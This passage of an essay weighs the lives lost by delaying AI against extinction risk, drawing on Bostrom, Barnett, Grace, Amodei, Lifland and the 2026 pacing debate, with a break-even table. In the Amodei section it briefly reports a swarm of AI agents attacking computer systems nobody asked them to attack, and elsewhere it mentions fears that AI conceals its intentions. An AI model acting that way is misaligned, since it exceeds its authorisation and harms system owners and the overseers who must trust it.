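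Their planner also gains only wealth from AI, not longer life. Jones found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality. Piper's argument is about deaths, so Jones's version with lower mortality and Bostrom's model are both closer to it.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything more than 196 years away accounts for only about 0.28% of the future's total value. In this framework, the planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years later. Someone who holds the impersonal view would find this absurd.

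### Consent and what people want

In the comments on Piper's post, one reader borrowed an analogy from the technology critic Tristan Harris, asking whether you would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die. Another commenter replied that the question leaves out the destination. Almost everybody would refuse to take that risk to visit a random country, this commenter argued, but answers would be more mixed if the plane were going to a utopia without scarcity, conflict or disease. A third reader pointed out that the passengers would get only a chance of utopia. The amended analogy is fairer to Piper's optimists, but the second commenter also wrote that everyone would be forced to board.

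Häggström's main complaint about Bostrom's 2026 paper is that it doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar objection online by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but it still helps to have someone work out the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does less to ease Häggström's fear that politicians and AI executives will treat the result as permission.

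Häggström also doubts that people want what the models maximise. He guesses that few people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey. The nearest evidence is in Bostrom's paper, which describes a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom takes this to show that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that they are reluctant to risk the time they have.

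Another critic pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic gives the same result whether AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the expected numbers are the same.

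Häggström's remaining objection is that he and many other people alive today care about future generations. Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral view, and worth studying separately for that reason.

Even a small concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results a great deal. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

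## What accelerationists and pause advocates answered

Some of the first readers to answer Piper thought she had conceded too much. Akash, who raised the aeroplane analogy on the Effective Altruism Forum, was glad that she had acknowledged the costs of caution but wanted her to stress that the risks are substantially larger. Akash wrote that most advocates of a pause still want AGI eventually, and that they should admit that slowing down for a few years or decades would be costly.

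For a delay of a few years, the arithmetic supports Akash. A 10% chance of extinction, the figure in the aeroplane analogy, means 820 million expected deaths among people now alive, or about fifteen years of deaths from all causes. More people than that would die during a delay of two decades, so the case for such a long delay depends on counting future generations as well. The comparison also favours delay too much, because it assumes that a slowdown would remove all of the risk, when it might remove only part. If ten years of caution cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would save an expected 410 million lives, but up to 550 million people would die waiting.

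Akash also distrusted the optimists because history is full of people who promised to solve everyone's problems. That is as much a reason to doubt the promised cures as to doubt that AI companies will manage the risks well. If the cures are doubtful, people lose less by waiting for them.

The better-known arguments about what is lost by delay concern the speed of AI or of progress in general. None was a reply to Piper, and one predates her post by nine years.

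### Andreessen and the charge of murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The first of these claims is close to what Piper had already granted. But Andreessen applied it to every slowdown, and preventing some of the deaths he mentioned, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, would take much less than AGI. A driverless car can prevent crashes without being able to do medical research, so a halt to training the largest general models need not delay driverless cars. He also gave no probability of catastrophe to weigh against the lives saved, writing only that he believed in neither utopia nor apocalypse.

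David Meyer asked in Fortune (2023) whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI could end. The first question doesn't address Piper's version of the argument, in which the cures come from the same general systems that a pause would delay. Piper had tried to answer the second question.

In an online exchange about AI regulation, two people argued over whether slowing research that could save lives counts as "murder". One pointed out that a patient can sue the factory whose carcinogen caused a cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. On this view, the disease kills the patient, and whoever slowed the research has failed to help. The other, who supported faster AI, answered that regulators stop willing researchers by force, and compared them to someone who harms a patient by holding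 a gun to the surgeon's head until the patient dies.

The surgeon comparison answers the retired scientist well, but it is a poor model of AI regulation. An ordinary operation endangers only the patient, who has usually agreed to it. A regulator who delays a dangerous AI system stops its developer from putting everyone else at risk, and most people accept the use of force for that. The supporter of faster AI admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. After that admission, the charge of murder adds nothing, because the deaths count in full either way and the dispute is over how many lives the delay would save.

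### Whether a pause would end

These calculations all depend on how long the delay lasts, and Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that nobody could promise a short one. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA did after 1974, but others become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

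Barnett thought a pause on AI would probably become entrenched too, because the conditions for lifting it would be hard to meet. Many people fear that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. If companies must prove that a system is safe before they may resume, and nobody knows how to prove it, the pause continues by default. People who want a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would also help keep it in place.

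Even a small chance that a pause turns into a long ban greatly raises the expected loss of life. On Piper's figures, a six-month pause would lead to up to 27 million deaths. If it had a one-in-ten chance of turning into a twenty-year ban, the expected delay would be almost two and a half years, and expected deaths would rise to about 135 million.

Barnett also worried about the jump in capabilities when a pause ends and companies can use all the computing power that has built up. Governments would see the jump coming and might extend the pause to avoid it.

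A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause would be dangerous, but it would also weaken the complaint about lost lives. If AI quickly catches up with where it would have been, cures arrive nearly on their old schedule and few people die because of the pause. Safety researchers also gain little time. An opponent can therefore argue that a short pause achieves nothing or that it kills many people, but it is hard to argue both at full strength.

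Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejected the fear that a pause on AI would never end. She compared it to a person on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argued that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She also thought it odd to trust today's society so much more than later ones that it should accept huge costs to make the decision itself.

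Barnett's own essay gives Piper some support. He argued that any country that broke a global ban could become richer than the rest of the world combined, so only something like a worldwide police state could keep a ban going for more than a few decades. Incentives that strong make an accidental permanent ban unlikely. They also suggest that a ban might end with the least cautious country breaking it first.

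But Grace's answer is about whether AI development would ever resume, and people alive today need it to resume within their lifetimes. Forty years is a short pause in the history of a species, but most of today's adults would be dead by the end of it. Grace also wrote that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule beside those of regulating too little. That claim is easy to defend for delays of a year or two, or for anyone who gives weight to future generations, but much harder to defend for a ban of several decades if only living people count.

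### Which consequences are predictable

By 2026 Barnett was arguing outright for faster AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) objected to weighing the deaths of people alive today against benefits that would appear over billions of years. He pointed out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data. He wanted to judge AI policy by its near-term effects because nobody can reliably predict its long-term effects.

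Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same long future in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014). He argued that material progress has a ceiling, because growth cannot continue for even a small part of the time humanity might have left. Distant descendants will live near that ceiling whether or not people today hurry. Reaching it a few years sooner does very little for them, so delay matters less than one would expect from the history of progress.

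Both arguments imply that the date of AGI has little effect on the far future. Christiano's doesn't address the loss to people like Piper's grandparents, who would not have lived to see progress reach its ceiling. It also assumes that there will be descendants, so people who accept it tend to care more about survival than speed.

Barnett also addressed survival, arguing that an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, but an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build its own civilisation and perhaps settle other planets. He would still call that an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, though not a loss of the whole future. This will not reassure readers who doubt that AI would be conscious, or who would not value what it did with the universe. It also does not refute Piper's argument, because she wrote mostly about people alive now, and their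 extinction within a few decades would be a near-term effect.

Barnett accepted that some delays are worthwhile. He would take a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both choices are consistent with the break-even figure of 0.67 points a year. (He overestimated the deaths over those ten years at nearly a billion. At Piper's rate, there would be about 550 million.) So he and Piper disagree less about how to weigh lives than about the facts. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk.

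His evidence was the history of other technologies. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed the next version. He thought AI was improving the same way, and he saw no empirical basis for believing that the good behaviour of current models was an elaborate deception.

This works for failures that people survive. Engineers can learn from a crash that kills the passengers, but nobody would be in a position to learn from a catastrophe of the kind Piper feared. One reader of Barnett's essay objected more simply that if safety comes from adapting to a technology as it spreads, very fast change makes adapting harder. That supports some limit on speed even if Barnett is right about how technologies become safe.

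### AI tools without AGI

Grace suspected in 2022 that narrower AI could deliver much of the benefit. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, turned that idea into a policy in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would keep companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AI tools that lack at least one of the three could still help people with research and medicine while staying under human control.

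One such tool helps radiologists screen for breast cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (2026), Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%, according to ecancer (2026).

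No plausible pause on frontier models would have stopped this trial. It is stronger evidence than most that some medical gains do not depend on AGI, because the researchers randomised the women. But it measured how many cancers radiologists found, not how many women survived. The gain is also tiny compared with what Piper had in mind. The World Health Organization estimates that breast cancer kills about 670,000 people a year, so even a tool that prevented all of those deaths would save only as many people in a year as die from all causes in four or five days.

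A commenter on Barnett's 2026 essay proposed speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. For the same reason, he expected better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing or cure cancer. General agents could help build everything else a cure needs, and he thought the ability that makes them useful also makes them dangerous.

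If he is right, slowing frontier AI delays the largest benefits, as Piper assumed. But the helium plants in his MRI example take time to build, as do hospitals, drug factories and networks for running trials. People can work on those during a slowdown with the help of existing AI, so a year's delay in AGI might delay the cures by less than a year.

Screening and other narrow tools somewhat reduce what a slowdown gives up, but nobody has shown that they can replace AI that does a researcher's whole job. They make the most difference for diseases where researchers already know what to look for. For ageing, where researchers don't, Piper's assumption is still the safer one.

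### The pacing debate of 2026

In 2023 the people asking for a slowdown were mostly outside the leading AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, when the list was slightly shorter, that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

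An unused tool causes no deaths, but several signatories also explained what kind of slowdown they had in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected their comments in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The policy analyst Dean Ball described a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, and thought that little anyone could do would delay AI's potential more than temporarily.

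Ball's version makes the harm from delay harder to see. If AI research becomes automated and its pace multiplies, a patient under a pacing policy might get a cure earlier than anyone predicted in 2023 but still later than without the policy. People would die because of that delay, so Piper's argument applies to pacing as well as to a pause, though pacing delays cures by fewer months.

Amodei (2026) had a personal reason to take the harm from delay seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalled that his father died of a disease that researchers cured just a few years later. He expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident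 involving the AI company Hugging Face. That incident gives some reason to doubt Barnett's confidence in current models, though it also fits his view that people learn from failures in use.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Piper had believed that the 2023 models were already worth years of study. If Amodei is right, a slowdown in 2023 would have led to more deaths and added little safety, and the same slowdown three years later is more worthwhile. He believed that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not say by how much. A two-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 1.3 percentage points to offset an upper bound of 110 million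 deaths.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. One of his proposals was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

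The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed as its Plan A an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require a deal with China. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

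Lifland also estimated how long the milder measures would delay AI. The 60-to-90-day waiting period would set back the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small model improvement. These are medians from very wide ranges. For illustration, the table converts the delays into deaths at 55 million a year. These death counts are upper bounds, because they assume that AI would have ended all deaths as soon as it reached the milestone.

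| Measure | Delay | Deaths, at most | Break-even risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start one large training run six weeks later | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 300,000 to 450,000 | about 0.005 points |
| 14-day waiting period throughout | 4 weeks, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 million | 0.05 points |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months, to the same milestone | 16 to 23 million | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
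| Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2028 (assumed) | 12 years | 660 million | 8 points |

For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the longer delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. That is a modest requirement if the extra months are spent testing models that companies would otherwise have used immediately to develop their successors.

Plan A has to reduce the risk far more to be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 10%, a twelve-year slowdown would have to eliminate four fifths of it, though less if the AI of the 2030s cures many people in the meantime. Lifland thinks the risk is large and that only a long slowdown can make it very small, so the plan is consistent with his forecast. It is a bad trade for anyone who shares Amodei's belief that a year or two would achieve most of the reduction in risk.

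### Piper since 2023

Piper has continued to write about the dangers of AI. In 2025 she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Argument. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and call for an international halt.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the trade-off in "The costs of caution" nearly disappears. Until someone learns how to build AI safely, delaying it would lose no lives, because an AI that kills everyone wouldn't cure anyone. In 2023 Piper feared that outcome but didn't treat it as certain, so in arguing for slowing down she had to count the people AI might have saved.
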